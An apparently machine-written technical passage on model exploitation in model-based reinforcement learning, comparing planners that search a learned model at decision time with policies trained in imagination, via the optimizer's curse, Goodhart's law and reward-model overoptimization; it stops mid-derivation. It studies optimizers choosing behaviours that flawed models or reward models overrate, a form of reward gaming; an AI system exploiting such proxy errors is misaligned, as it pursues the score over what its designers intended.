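# Whether trained policies exploit errors in learned models less than planners that search at decision time

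## Two ways to use a learned model, and what it means to exploit one

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns a model that predicts the consequences of its actions and uses the predictions to decide how to act. Testing an action in the model takes a little computation, while testing it on a real robot takes time and sometimes destroys the robot. But every learned model is wrong somewhere, and an agent that searches hard for actions with excellent predicted results may end up choosing the ones the model is wrong about. Researchers call this model exploitation.

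An agent can search a learned model afresh before every action, or it can train a policy inside the model beforehand and then act from the policy alone. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) follows common usage in calling the first decision-time planning, which uses the model to select actions, and the second background planning, which uses the model to update a policy. Both optimize against the same flawed predictions. Whether the trained policy exploits the flaws less is disputed, partly because people mean different things by "exploit" and "less".

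### States, returns and the learned model

Suppose a small wheeled robot is in one of two rooms, separated by a wall with a single door, and its goal is in the other room. At time $t$ the robot is in a state $s_t$ (its position and heading, perhaps a camera image) and takes an action $a_t$, a short push in some direction. The environment moves it to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and gives a reward $r_t$, such as ten points on arrival and a small deduction for every step. The return is the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions, and its value $J(\pi)$ is its average return. Much of the robotics literature instead minimizes a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

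A learned model, or world model, is a network trained on recorded transitions to predict the next state, and often the reward, after an action. Many current models predict a latent state, which is a compact vector that an encoder computes from the camera image, and do not predict the image itself. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes a mismatch between the model's training, which minimizes prediction error, and the agent's job, which is to maximize reward. A model trained on a thousand drives across open floor can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about the strip of wall beside the door, because the robot seldom touched it.

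Two other networks often contribute to the score of an imagined trip. A critic estimates the long-run reward from a state, or from an action in a state, so the agent can imagine a few steps and use the critic's estimate for the rest. A reward model scores outcomes or answers in place of the true objective. For example, the robot's designers might train one on people's judgments of photographs showing where the robot stopped. An agent can exploit errors in either network just as it can exploit errors in the predicted motion.

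Put together, the predicted return of a sequence of $H$ actions from state $s$ is

$$\hat J(s, a_{0:H-1}) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\, \hat r(\hat s_h, a_h) + \gamma^H\, \hat V(\hat s_H),$$

where $\hat s_0 = s$, the learned model supplies each later $\hat s_h$, $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\hat V$ is the critic. Without the hat, $J(s, a_{0:H-1})$ is what the same actions would earn in the real environment.

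### Searching before each action

The standard form of decision-time planning is model-predictive control (MPC), in which an agent plans a short action sequence, executes its beginning, observes the result and plans again. The planning step needs a search method, most commonly the cross-entropy method (CEM) in this literature. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026) describe the combined loop in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*. For the robot, it runs as follows.

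1. Draw $N$ action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation for every action in the sequence, and clip any action that exceeds the motors' limits.
2. Roll out each sequence in the learned model from the robot's current state and compute its predicted return.
3. Keep the $K$ best-scoring sequences, known as the elites.
4. Set the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian to those of the elites, with a floor on the standard deviation so that the search does not collapse too early. Go back to step 1 and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
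5. Execute the first action of the best sequence found.
6. Observe where the robot really is and start again from there.

In the first round the imagined trips scatter in all directions, and most of them stop at the wall. A few pass near the door and score well, and refitting the Gaussian to them concentrates later rounds on the doorway. Some implementations return the mean of the final Gaussian instead of the best sample. The next search usually starts from the previous plan shifted by one step, which *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) lists among the standard modifications. The search budget is the number of candidates per round and the number of rounds. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied a planner on almost exactly the robot's task, a simulated benchmark called Wall in which an agent must pass through a door between two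 rooms. The planner draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and refits to the best 30 each time, so one plan takes 9,000 imagined trips.

The model's scores determine both which plan is selected and where the search samples next, so a sequence that the model overrates in round one pulls later samples toward it. Cai and colleagues isolated this effect on two simulated walking and running tasks. They let CEM draw its first batch as usual, but replaced the model's choice of elites with the 32 candidates that did best when executed in the simulator. They used the same model, uncorrected, in every later round. Correcting only the first ranking lowered the true cost of the finally selected sequence in all 12 combinations of task and random seed.

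Gradient-based planners differentiate the predicted return with respect to the actions and adjust the actions to increase it, so they do not depend on random samples alone (*Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization*, 2020). Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) samples as CEM does, but it averages all the samples with weights that fall exponentially with cost, whereas CEM counts the elites equally and ignores the rest. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) used a form of MPPI to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track.

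### Training a policy in imagination

The alternative is to do the optimization during training. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a generic version of the training loop. The agent acts in the real environment for a while, stores the transitions and updates the model on them. It then draws a starting state from the stored data and runs the current policy network, the actor, inside the model. The actor proposes an action, the model returns a next state and a reward, and this repeats for a set number of steps. After many of these simulated runs, training shifts the actor's weights $\theta$ toward actions with higher predicted return and shifts the critic's predictions toward the returns from the runs. The agent then goes back to the real environment to collect more data. At deployment, the actor maps the robot's state to a push in one pass through the network,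 without searching or calling the model.

The Dreamer family of agents works this way. Its predecessor, PlaNet, planned with MPC in a learned latent model, so closely related models have served both uses. Other agents, starting with Richard Sutton's Dyna, train the policy on both real and imagined transitions.

Such a policy is called amortized, a term from accounting. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces it to the idea of spreading out costs. The agent does the optimization during training and uses the result for all later decisions, which can make those decisions much faster. In an example from image modeling, Amos reports that a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

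The difference between the two uses fits in two lines. The planner solves

$$\hat a(s) = \arg\max_{a_{0:H-1}} \hat J(s, a_{0:H-1})$$

for the one state $s$ in which the robot stands. Training in imagination solves

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}\big[\hat J(s, \pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $\hat J(s, \pi_\theta)$ is the predicted return when the network chooses every action from $s$ onward and $p$ is the distribution of starting states. So the planner takes a maximum over actions, for one state; training takes a maximum over network weights, for the average over states. A planner in the doorway can fit its actions to that spot and nothing else. A change of weights that helps in the doorway may hurt in the far corner, and training has to weigh one against the other, which is where the argument that trained policies exploit less begins.

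A network of unlimited capacity, perfectly trained, would have no such trade to make and would output the best-scoring action everywhere. Real networks fall short, and the amortization gap measures by how much:

$$\Delta_\theta(s) = \max_{a_{0:H-1}} \hat J(s, a_{0:H-1}) - \hat J(s, \pi_\theta) \;\ge\; 0.$$

*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) defines the gap for policy networks trained against a critic as the difference between what the network achieves on its training objective and what the best action distribution of the same form would achieve. In plots for a simulated hopping robot, the network's output was visibly off the optimum, but this reduced test performance only slightly.

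Every term in the definition has a hat, meaning that it is a learned estimate. The gap compares the network with the best behavior according to the model or critic, not in the real environment, so closing it helps only to the extent that the scores are accurate. Marino and colleagues replaced the one-pass network with an optimizer that refines its action over several steps. The optimizer came closer to the optimum, but at the default setting it also inflated the critic's estimates more than the one-pass network did. To reduce the overestimation, they had to raise the penalty on disagreement between two critics from 1 to 2.5.

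The inequality above holds for a deterministic model, in which a policy started from $s$ traces a single action sequence. In a stochastic model, a policy can also beat a fixed sequence without exploiting model errors. Murphy gives an example in which going up leads, by a coin flip, to one of two states. The right second action depends on the state and earns 30, while the wrong one earns nothing. Going down first earns a sure 20. Any fixed sequence that starts with up averages 15, so the planner goes down. A policy that observes the state before choosing its second action goes up and earns 30. Replanning after the first step doesn't help the planner, because it has already gone down. Researchers who compare a policy with an open-loop planner in a noisy environment may therefore mistake this difference for a difference in exploitation.

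### What counts as exploitation

Model exploitation means choosing a behavior whose predicted return is high only because the model overestimates it. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) compares this to video game players finding a glitch that gives them unlimited lives, except that the agent's glitch exists only in its model. The usual cause is that the policy visits states far from the training data. Exploitation is a risk whether the model is used for planning or for training a policy, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial by Sergey Levine and colleagues, discusses both cases.

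Suppose the model has seen few collisions and predicts that a certain series of hard pushes will carry the robot straight through the wall. The planner exploits this error when it chooses the pushes because they score better than the detour by the door. The robot executes the plan and is still in the first room. Tian and colleagues recorded such plans on the Wall task with DINO-WM, a world model that predicts in the feature space of a pretrained image encoder. The model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent finished on the wrong side of the wall. They call a plan adversarial if it succeeds in the model's forecast but fails when the agent carries it out, and genuine if it really gets the agent to the goal. In all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, the predicted final state looked normal, lying as close to the training data as a real camera frame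 does.

Attempts to make the notion exact go in two directions. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes the usual formalization as a bound on overestimation, $\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) \le C$: the agent may earn up to $C$ less than the model predicts, and a small $C$ means little exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) looks at order instead of size. There a learned model is exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

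$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, unless the model is trivial or gets every comparison right.

The two definitions can disagree. A model that adds ten points to every behavior's score has a large $C$ but still identifies the best behavior. A model that wrongly predicts a collision with the door frame underrates the trip through the door, so the robot stays where it is. This model reverses the order of two behaviors without overrating either. The ordering definition also leaves out the optimizer. It establishes that the model misranks some policies, but a planner and a trained actor could differ completely in how often they choose those policies. The size of the overestimate for the chosen behavior is therefore more useful for comparing the two, and experimenters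 can measure it. *Dream-MPC* (2026), for example, compares predicted with actual returns on a simulated two-link pendulum, over ten episodes for each of three random seeds, and finds small differences. It attributes them to a short prediction horizon, helped by replanning at every step.

Prediction error is different from exploitation. If the robot's model places the end of every trip five centimeters too close to the goal, the robot still picks the right trip. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally, showing that only the part of the error that varies between candidates can change which one is chosen. In practice, it matters more that a model with a very low average error can still be exploitable if its errors occur where an optimizer will search.

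A planner can also fail because its search never tries a good plan, rather than because of an error in the model. Jia and colleagues devised a check for this, which uses the planner's own cost function to score an action sequence known to solve the task. If that sequence has a lower cost than every candidate the planner tried, the planner would have chosen it if the search had sampled it, so the failure is one of search. Otherwise the failure is one of scoring. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target pose, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures were search failures. On Metaworld, a suite of robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had the lower cost, so every failure there was a scoring failure. In one of those tasks, the model predicted that CEM's chosen action would open a door, but the door stayed half open. The goal measure itself was sound there. It separated successes from failures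 with a score of 0.94 when applied to the images the simulator produced, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions of those images.

The two kinds of failure can coincide. On a door-navigation task like the one Tian and colleagues used, Jia and colleagues labeled 19 of 25 failures as search failures. This is consistent with the adversarial plans that Tian and colleagues found, because a plan can be overrated and still score worse than a solution the search never sampled. Cai and colleagues' experiment suggests that model errors can also cause search failures, since overrated elites early in a search steer the sampling away from good candidates. In a trained policy, the counterpart of a search failure is the amortization gap, where the network produces one action although the model would score another one higher.

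### Four meanings of "exploits less"

The claim that a trained policy exploits its model less than a planner does is most simply read as a claim about individual decisions. To test it, we can give both the same model and the same state, let each choose a behavior, and compare the overestimates $\hat J - J$ for their choices. Alternatively, we can count how often each picks a behavior that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

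Another reading of the question compares planners and trained policies at equal computation. One planner in Cai and colleagues' study scores 993 imagined sequences per decision, or 496,500 over a 500-decision test episode. A trained actor scores none at test time, but its training may have used many millions of imagined steps. Which of the two exploits less per unit of compute therefore depends on whether training counts and, if so, how many episodes it is spread over. It also depends on how many candidates the planner scores, since that number affects how strongly selection favors overrated sequences.

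A practitioner may care about neither of these and ask how much true return is lost overall. Let $a^*$ be the behavior that is really best from some state and $b$ the behavior chosen. The loss splits exactly:

$$J(a^*) - J(b) = \underbrace{J(a^*) - \hat J(a^*)}_{\text{underrating of the best}} + \underbrace{\hat J(a^*) - \hat J(b)}_{\text{shortfall by the model's score}} + \underbrace{\hat J(b) - J(b)}_{\text{overrating of the choice}}.$$

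With a perfect search, the shortfall is zero or negative. For an actor in a deterministic model, it can be as large as the amortization gap. Suppose the best trip through the door is worth 9, and the model scores it correctly. The planner picks a trip that the model scores at 10 but that earns 8, because the robot clips the frame. The actor takes a cautious route that the model scores at 7 and that earns 6.5. The model overrates the actor's choice by 0.5 and the planner's by 2, so the actor exploits the model less per decision. But the actor earns 2.5 points less than the best trip, while the planner earns only 1 less, so a low rate of exploitation can simply result from weak optimization.

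Finally, the claim may concern what remains after someone corrects the model. Suppose the engineers collect more collision data and retrain the model, which now predicts that walls stop robots. The planner uses the new predictions at its next decision and carries over only a shifted copy of its last plan. The actor's weights still encode what scored well in the old model, so it keeps pushing at the wall until it is trained further. A one-pass policy network has no access to the objective when it acts, as Marino and colleagues note, so it cannot adapt to a changed objective without more training.

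## How searching over more candidates selects model errors

Suppose the robot's model is right on average, as likely to overestimate any given trip as to underestimate it. The trip the planner executes will still tend to turn out worse than predicted. A trip can score well because it is good or because the model's error favors it, and choosing the highest score selects for both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where a company might estimate the value of several ways to develop an oil field and pick the one with the highest estimate.

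### The optimizer's curse

The proof is short. Let $b$ be the behavior with the highest predicted return and $a^*$ the one that is really best. Then

$$\hat J(b) - J(b) \;\ge\; \hat J(b) - J(a^*) \;\ge\; \hat J(a^*) - J(a^*).$$

The first inequality holds because $a^*$ is truly at least as good as $b$, and the second because $b$ scores at least as high as $a^*$. The identity of $a^*$ doesn't depend on the model's errors, so if predictions are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The average overestimate of the chosen behavior therefore cannot be negative. *Optimizer's Curse* (2020), a set of lecture notes that reproduces pages of Smith and Winkler's paper, gives the proof in this form. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent or that their distribution has a particular shape.

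The size of the overestimate does depend on those things. In the simplest case, all $n$ candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The errors alone then decide the choice, and the average overestimate is $\sigma m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give

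$$m_n \approx \big(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942\big)^4,$$

which comes to 2.5 for 100 candidates, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. So the overestimate keeps growing, but slowly: a thousand times more search, from 10 candidates to 10,000, makes it two and a half times as large. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the simple upper bound $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, and to double that bound a planner would have to raise $n$ to the fourth power.

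The overestimate is largest when the candidates are equally good. Smith and Winkler also simulated three candidates whose true values lie a distance $\Delta$ apart, with errors of standard deviation 1. Their published figures contained a simulation error, so the figures here are the larger ones from their 2007 correction to the paper. At $\Delta = 0$ the average overestimate is 0.85. At $\Delta = 1$ it is 0.54, and the best candidate has the highest estimate 73% of the time. At $\Delta = 3$ it is 0.07, and the best candidate almost always has the highest estimate.

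Positively correlated errors reduce the overestimate too. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the overestimate becomes $\sigma m_n \sqrt{1-\rho}$, because an error that all candidates share cannot affect the choice. At a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate is half what it would be with independent errors. A learned model probably makes similar errors about similar trips, so a planner that compares a hundred slight variations on one trip has less to exploit than if the errors were independent.

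For the 9,000 imagined trips behind one plan on the Wall task, the formula $\sigma m_n$ gives an overestimate of $3.8\sigma$, but it assumes that the planner draws every trip from the same distribution, without using earlier results. CEM instead steers later rounds toward sequences that the model overrated in earlier ones, and it can find larger overestimates near them. Gradient-based planners change their actions directly in the direction that increases such an error. The formula may therefore be far too low for both kinds of planner.

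### When some candidates really are better

So far more search has brought only more disappointment, because there was nothing good to find. Now let the true returns of the candidates vary, with a normal distribution of mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and keep the errors independent of them with variance $\sigma^2$. A predicted return $p$ is the true return $v$ plus the error, so its variance is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. For normal variables, the expected value of $v$ given $p$ lies on a straight line with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(v,p)/\mathrm{Var}(p)$. Since the error is independent of $v$, the covariance is just $\tau^2$, and

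$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid p] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(p-\mu).$$

The fraction is the share of a predicted advantage that is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same formula for reward models, where best-of-N sampling is this kind of search.

The best-scoring of $n$ candidates has an average predicted advantage of $m_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ over the mean. Multiplying by the real share, and by what is left over, gives

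$$\text{true gain} = m_n\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{overestimate} = m_n\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

Both are proportional to $m_n$, so more search raises both. Suppose the true returns of the robot's candidate trips have a standard deviation of 3 points and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5, and 9/25, or 36%, of any predicted advantage is real.

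| Candidates | Predicted advantage of the winner | True gain | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 | 6.9 | 12.3 |

If we measure exploitation by the overestimate, the planner exploits the model far more with 10,000 candidates than with 10. The robot still earns about 4 points more with 10,000. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only kind of error, true reward would always rise with predicted reward, so when true reward falls instead, another kind of error must be present.

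The model's scores track true value less closely among the top candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that, for normal distributions, the correlation between score and true value among candidates above a threshold goes to zero as the threshold rises, even though their average true value keeps growing. The paper calls this a benign case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For the robot's trips, the correlation is 0.6 overall but less than 0.2 among trips that score more than 20 points above the mean.

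Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy replaces each prediction with the expected true value given that prediction, which removes the average disappointment if the assumed distributions are right. When all errors have the same variance, this shrinks every score toward the mean by the same factor, so the planner makes the same choice but expects less from it. The remedy can change the choice when the model is more reliable about some trips than others. Suppose one trip is predicted to be 10 points above average in a region where errors have a standard deviation of 4, and another is predicted to be 8 points above average where the standard deviation is 1. Their expected true values are 3.6 and 7.2 points above average, so the planner should switch to the second.

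*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more extreme example, where true values have a variance of 1 and each score is off by either +10 or −10 with equal probability. Choosing the highest score usually selects a candidate with a +10 error. A Bayesian can infer the error from the score and remove almost all of it, but the calculation is often infeasible and requires a prior distribution of errors, which may be unknown.

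### Heavy-tailed errors

Large normal errors are so rare that a very high score must come partly from the true return. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when large errors are more common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-\lambda x}$ with $\lambda > 0$. In one part of the paper, the agent accepts a random candidate from those that score at least $t$, and a higher $t$ represents harder optimization.

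They prove that if the error $e$ is independent of the true value $v$, has a heavy tail (in a slightly stricter sense) and has a sufficiently heavier tail than $v$, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[v \mid v + e \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[v].$$

In the limit, the agent does no better than by picking a candidate at random. By contrast, if the chance of a large error falls faster than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

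A rough calculation shows why. Suppose true returns have a standard normal distribution and an error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for $x \ge 1$. An average trip needs an error of at least 20 to score 20 or more, while a trip two standard deviations above average needs an error of at least 18. The smaller error is about 1.4 times as likely, but such good trips are only about one-seventh as common as average ones. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore ordinary trips with large errors. Among trips that score at least $t$, the expected true return is about $3/t$ for large $t$, which is 0.15 at a threshold of 20 and 0.03 at 100. If the errors were instead normal with variance 1, half of the 20 points would be true return.

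So as search increases, true return first rises and then falls back to the average, but no lower as long as the errors are independent of the true returns. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form occurs.

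Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two language reward models for evidence of heavy-tailed errors. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the other reward model's scores for random token strings. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. There is some reason to expect heavier tails in models of motion. A rollout feeds each predicted state into the next prediction, so errors can multiply, and a product of many random factors tends toward a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed.

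### Errors that favor bad behavior

Whether errors are independent of true value matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors have light tails and the model is unbiased at every level of true value, yet search still fails. True values are standard normal. For candidates within one standard deviation of the average, the errors are normal with a variance of 4, and for all others the model is exactly right. Very high scores come far more often from mediocre candidates with large errors than from excellent candidates, so the expected true value goes back to zero as the score rises. A robot's model might have errors like these if engineers trained it on expert drives and recorded crashes, with little in between.

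Errors can also be largest for the worst behavior, and then search does real damage. If true returns and errors are jointly normal with covariance $c$, as in one of the cases that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze, the real share of a predicted advantage becomes

$$\frac{\tau^2 + c}{\tau^2+\sigma^2+2c}.$$

They assume that true returns vary more than errors do, which keeps the share positive. Otherwise, it can be negative. With the robot's variances of 9 for true returns and 16 for errors, and a covariance of −10, the share is −0.2, so each extra point of predicted return lowers the true return by 0.2 points on average. A model with little collision data could have such errors, because the trips it overrates most are the ones that hit the wall.

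Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed version, in which true values cannot be negative and large errors tend to accompany small true values. In this version, the expected true value falls to zero as the score rises. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, and the agent would do better choosing at random.

### Errors outside the training data

Such dependence usually comes from extrapolation. *Embedded Agency* follows a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, in which selecting for noise is "regressional" Goodhart and failure in unfamiliar extremes is "extremal" Goodhart. The paper compares the difference between the two to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behavior.

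Let $d$ be the strength of a push toward the door, and let its true return be $4d - d^2$. Harder pushes get the robot there sooner until, beyond $d = 2$, it starts to skid. The engineers have data only for strengths between 0 and 1. They fit a straight line to these data by least squares and get $3d + 1/6$, which is off by at most 1/6 within that range. The planner draws candidate strengths from a standard normal distribution and always chooses the hardest push. With 10 candidates, the chosen push has an average predicted return of 4.8 and an average true return of 3.4. With 100 candidates, these averages are 7.7 and 3.6; with 1,000, they are 9.9 and 2.3; and with 10,000, they are 11.7 and 0.5.

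This example has no noise, and a test on held-out data from the same range would show almost no model error. Some extrapolation even helps, since the best push in the training range earns only 3. Tian and colleagues saw a similar pattern on the Wall task, where the true cost of CEM's plan began to rise partway through the search while the predicted cost kept falling.

Forbidding pushes above 1 would solve the robot's problem here but not the general one, because a sequence can be unlike the training data even when each action in it is ordinary. Tian and colleagues clipped every action to the training range on a task of moving a cube with a robot arm. After finding a working plan, the search still replaced it with a failing one as often as it did without clipping.

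### Reversals that no imperfect model avoids

All these results depend on what the errors look like. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers imperfect models in general. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. Its main theorem is that such a pair exists whenever the set of policies contains an open subset, neither the model nor reality gives all policies in the set the same value, and the two don't rank them identically.

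A set of policies contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every slight variation on it, where a variation may change the action probabilities in each state separately. The proof compares the direction of policy change that raises true return fastest with the direction that raises predicted return fastest. If these directions differ anywhere in the open subset, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. If they agree everywhere in the subset, the model must rank all policies correctly. This is because returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities when there are finitely many states and actions, so what holds in a small region holds for all policies.

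Restricting the agent to sensible policies doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within a given margin of the best, however small, and the set of policies that put, say, at least 99% probability on one action in every state.

Many of these reversals could be too small to matter. The paper therefore introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and counts a reversal only if the true and predicted returns both differ by more than $\varepsilon$, in opposite directions. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the model's worst error, measured as the largest total variation distance between predicted and true next-state probabilities for any state and action. (This is the greatest amount by which the model can misjudge the probability of any set of next states.) No reversal beyond the tolerance is possible as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at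 most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is $\sqrt{400} = 20$, so the safe horizon is $(2+20)/2 = 11$ steps. Extending the horizon to 101 steps would require reducing the model error to 0.0001, a hundredth of its original value.

The bound is tight. In the paper's example of this, a robot earns 1 point per step for staying on a platform. One action keeps it there and the other tips it off with probability 0.01 at each step, but the model swaps the two actions' effects. At an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action earns 11 points and always taking the risky one earns 10, while the model predicts the reverse. At a horizon of 100, the same small error reverses a difference of about 50 points.

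Within the safe horizon, the bound behind the formula also limits the optimizer's curse. In the worked case, every policy's predicted return is within 1 point of its true return, so even an exhaustive search cannot select a policy whose return the model overestimates by more than that. But $\delta$ is the largest error anywhere in the model, and it can be large even when the average error is low. If the model assigns probability 1 to the robot passing through a stretch of wall that always stops it, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 2 steps.

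The theorem shows that exploitable pairs exist, but not which optimizer, if any, will find them. It also doesn't cover every trained policy, because a network with too few weights to adjust its action probabilities separately in each state may represent a set of policies with no open subset. In that case, the theorem doesn't guarantee a reversal or rule one out.

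## The argument that behavior shared across states exploits less

A network too small to choose its action separately in every state may be unable to exploit an error in just one of them. This is the main argument for expecting trained policies to exploit less, and it has three premises:

1. Many of a learned model's errors are state-specific, so they occur in a few states and not in others like them.
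2. One policy network must serve all states, so training can exploit an error in one state only by changing behavior in others too.
3. A planner optimizes for one state at a time, so nothing in the other states counts against exploiting an error in this one.

If all three conditions hold, training averages out isolated errors, while a planner encounters each one separately. But how isolated the errors are depends on the model, and how similarly a network must treat different states depends on its size.

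### A toy case with 100 states

Suppose an agent visits 100 states equally often and has two actions. Action A is really worth 1 in every state, and action B is worth 0. The model scores A correctly everywhere but overrates B in some states. A planner picks the higher-scoring action in each state. A policy that must take the same action in every state, the most extreme kind of sharing, picks the action with the higher average score.

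Suppose the model scores B at 3 in five states and at 0 in the rest. The planner chooses B in those five states and earns 0.95 on average. B's average score across all states is only 0.15, so the uniform policy chooses A everywhere and makes no mistakes. This is the result the argument predicts.

If the model instead scores B at 1.2 in every state, averaging doesn't help, because the average of 100 equal errors is the same error. Both agents choose B everywhere and earn nothing.

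Now suppose the model scores B at 30 in five states. The planner still errs in only those five, because its choice doesn't depend on how far B outscores A. But B's average score across the 100 states is now 1.5, so the uniform policy chooses B in all of them, including the 95 where the model correctly scores it at 0. Training weighs errors by their size, so a large enough error in a few states can make the policy choose wrongly in all the others. With five faulty states, this happens when the model scores B above 20 in each.

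| Model's score for B | Planner's mistakes | Planner's true return | Uniform policy's mistakes | Uniform policy's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in five states, 0 elsewhere | 5 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 in all states | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 in five states, 0 elsewhere | 5 | 0.95 | 100 | 0 |

In the last row, the average overestimate is 1.5 points for both agents, because the model's prediction is correct for each of the uniform policy's 95 extra mistakes. However, the uniform policy loses 20 times as much true return as the other agent.

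A large network can learn the five exceptions. The weights with the highest predicted return then output B in exactly those states, so the network makes the same five mistakes as the planner. A network between these extremes might sort the states into 20 groups of five and act the same way within each group. If the five states where the model scores B at 3 fall into five different groups, B averages 0.6 in each of those groups and the network chooses A throughout. If the five states form one group, B averages 3 there and the network errs in all five. So the network exploits the model's errors more when they follow distinctions that the network can represent. The robot's collision errors probably do, since they all occur near walls, and even a small network can learn to behave differently near walls.

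A uniform policy also can't take advantage of real exceptions. If B really were worth 3 in the five states, the planner would earn 1.10 on average and the uniform policy 1.

The results change if the network learns to imitate the planner's choices instead of maximizing predicted return. Imitation depends on how often the planner chose each action, regardless of how large the scores were. The planner chose A in 95 of 100 states, so a uniform policy that imitates the most common choice takes A everywhere, even when the model scores B at 30. The policy copies the planner's mistake only if the planner makes it in most states.

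Real errors are neither perfectly isolated nor perfectly shared. Suppose every score is off by a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, independently for each action and state. The planner chooses B whenever B's error exceeds A's by more than 1, which happens in 24% of states. For the uniform policy, the average difference between the errors has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a mistake would take a deviation seven times that large. Now let the errors for the same action have a correlation of 0.5 between any two states. The planner still errs in 24 states on average. The uniform policy has a 16% chance of erring in all 100, or 16 on average, so it has lost two-thirds of its advantage. At a correlation of 1 it has none left. (Correlation between different candidates in the same state, by contrast, protects the planner.)

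Independent errors are realistic for a model that keeps a separate table entry for each state and action. A neural network uses the same weights to make predictions for similar states, so its errors probably recur in neighboring states. This makes the errors harder to average out, which weakens the protection a policy is supposed to get from sharing behavior across states. Researchers have tested how much protection remains by running both kinds of optimizer against the same critic.

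### What a smaller set of policies buys

The argument can be made formal by treating exploitation as overfitting. In supervised learning, a very flexible model can fit the noise in its training data and then predict new data badly. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) applies this idea to agents that estimate a model from data and follow the policy that is optimal in that model. The agent selects from a set of policies, and a larger set gives it more opportunity to fit the model's errors.

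They control the size of this set through the discount factor $\gamma$ used for planning, which can be lower than the true one. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters, so a single policy is optimal whatever the transitions are, barring ties. They prove that raising $\gamma$ never removes a policy from the set of those that could be optimal under some transition function. To see why, take transitions that make a policy optimal at $\gamma$, and add a probability

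$$\alpha = \frac{1-\gamma/\gamma'}{1-\gamma}$$

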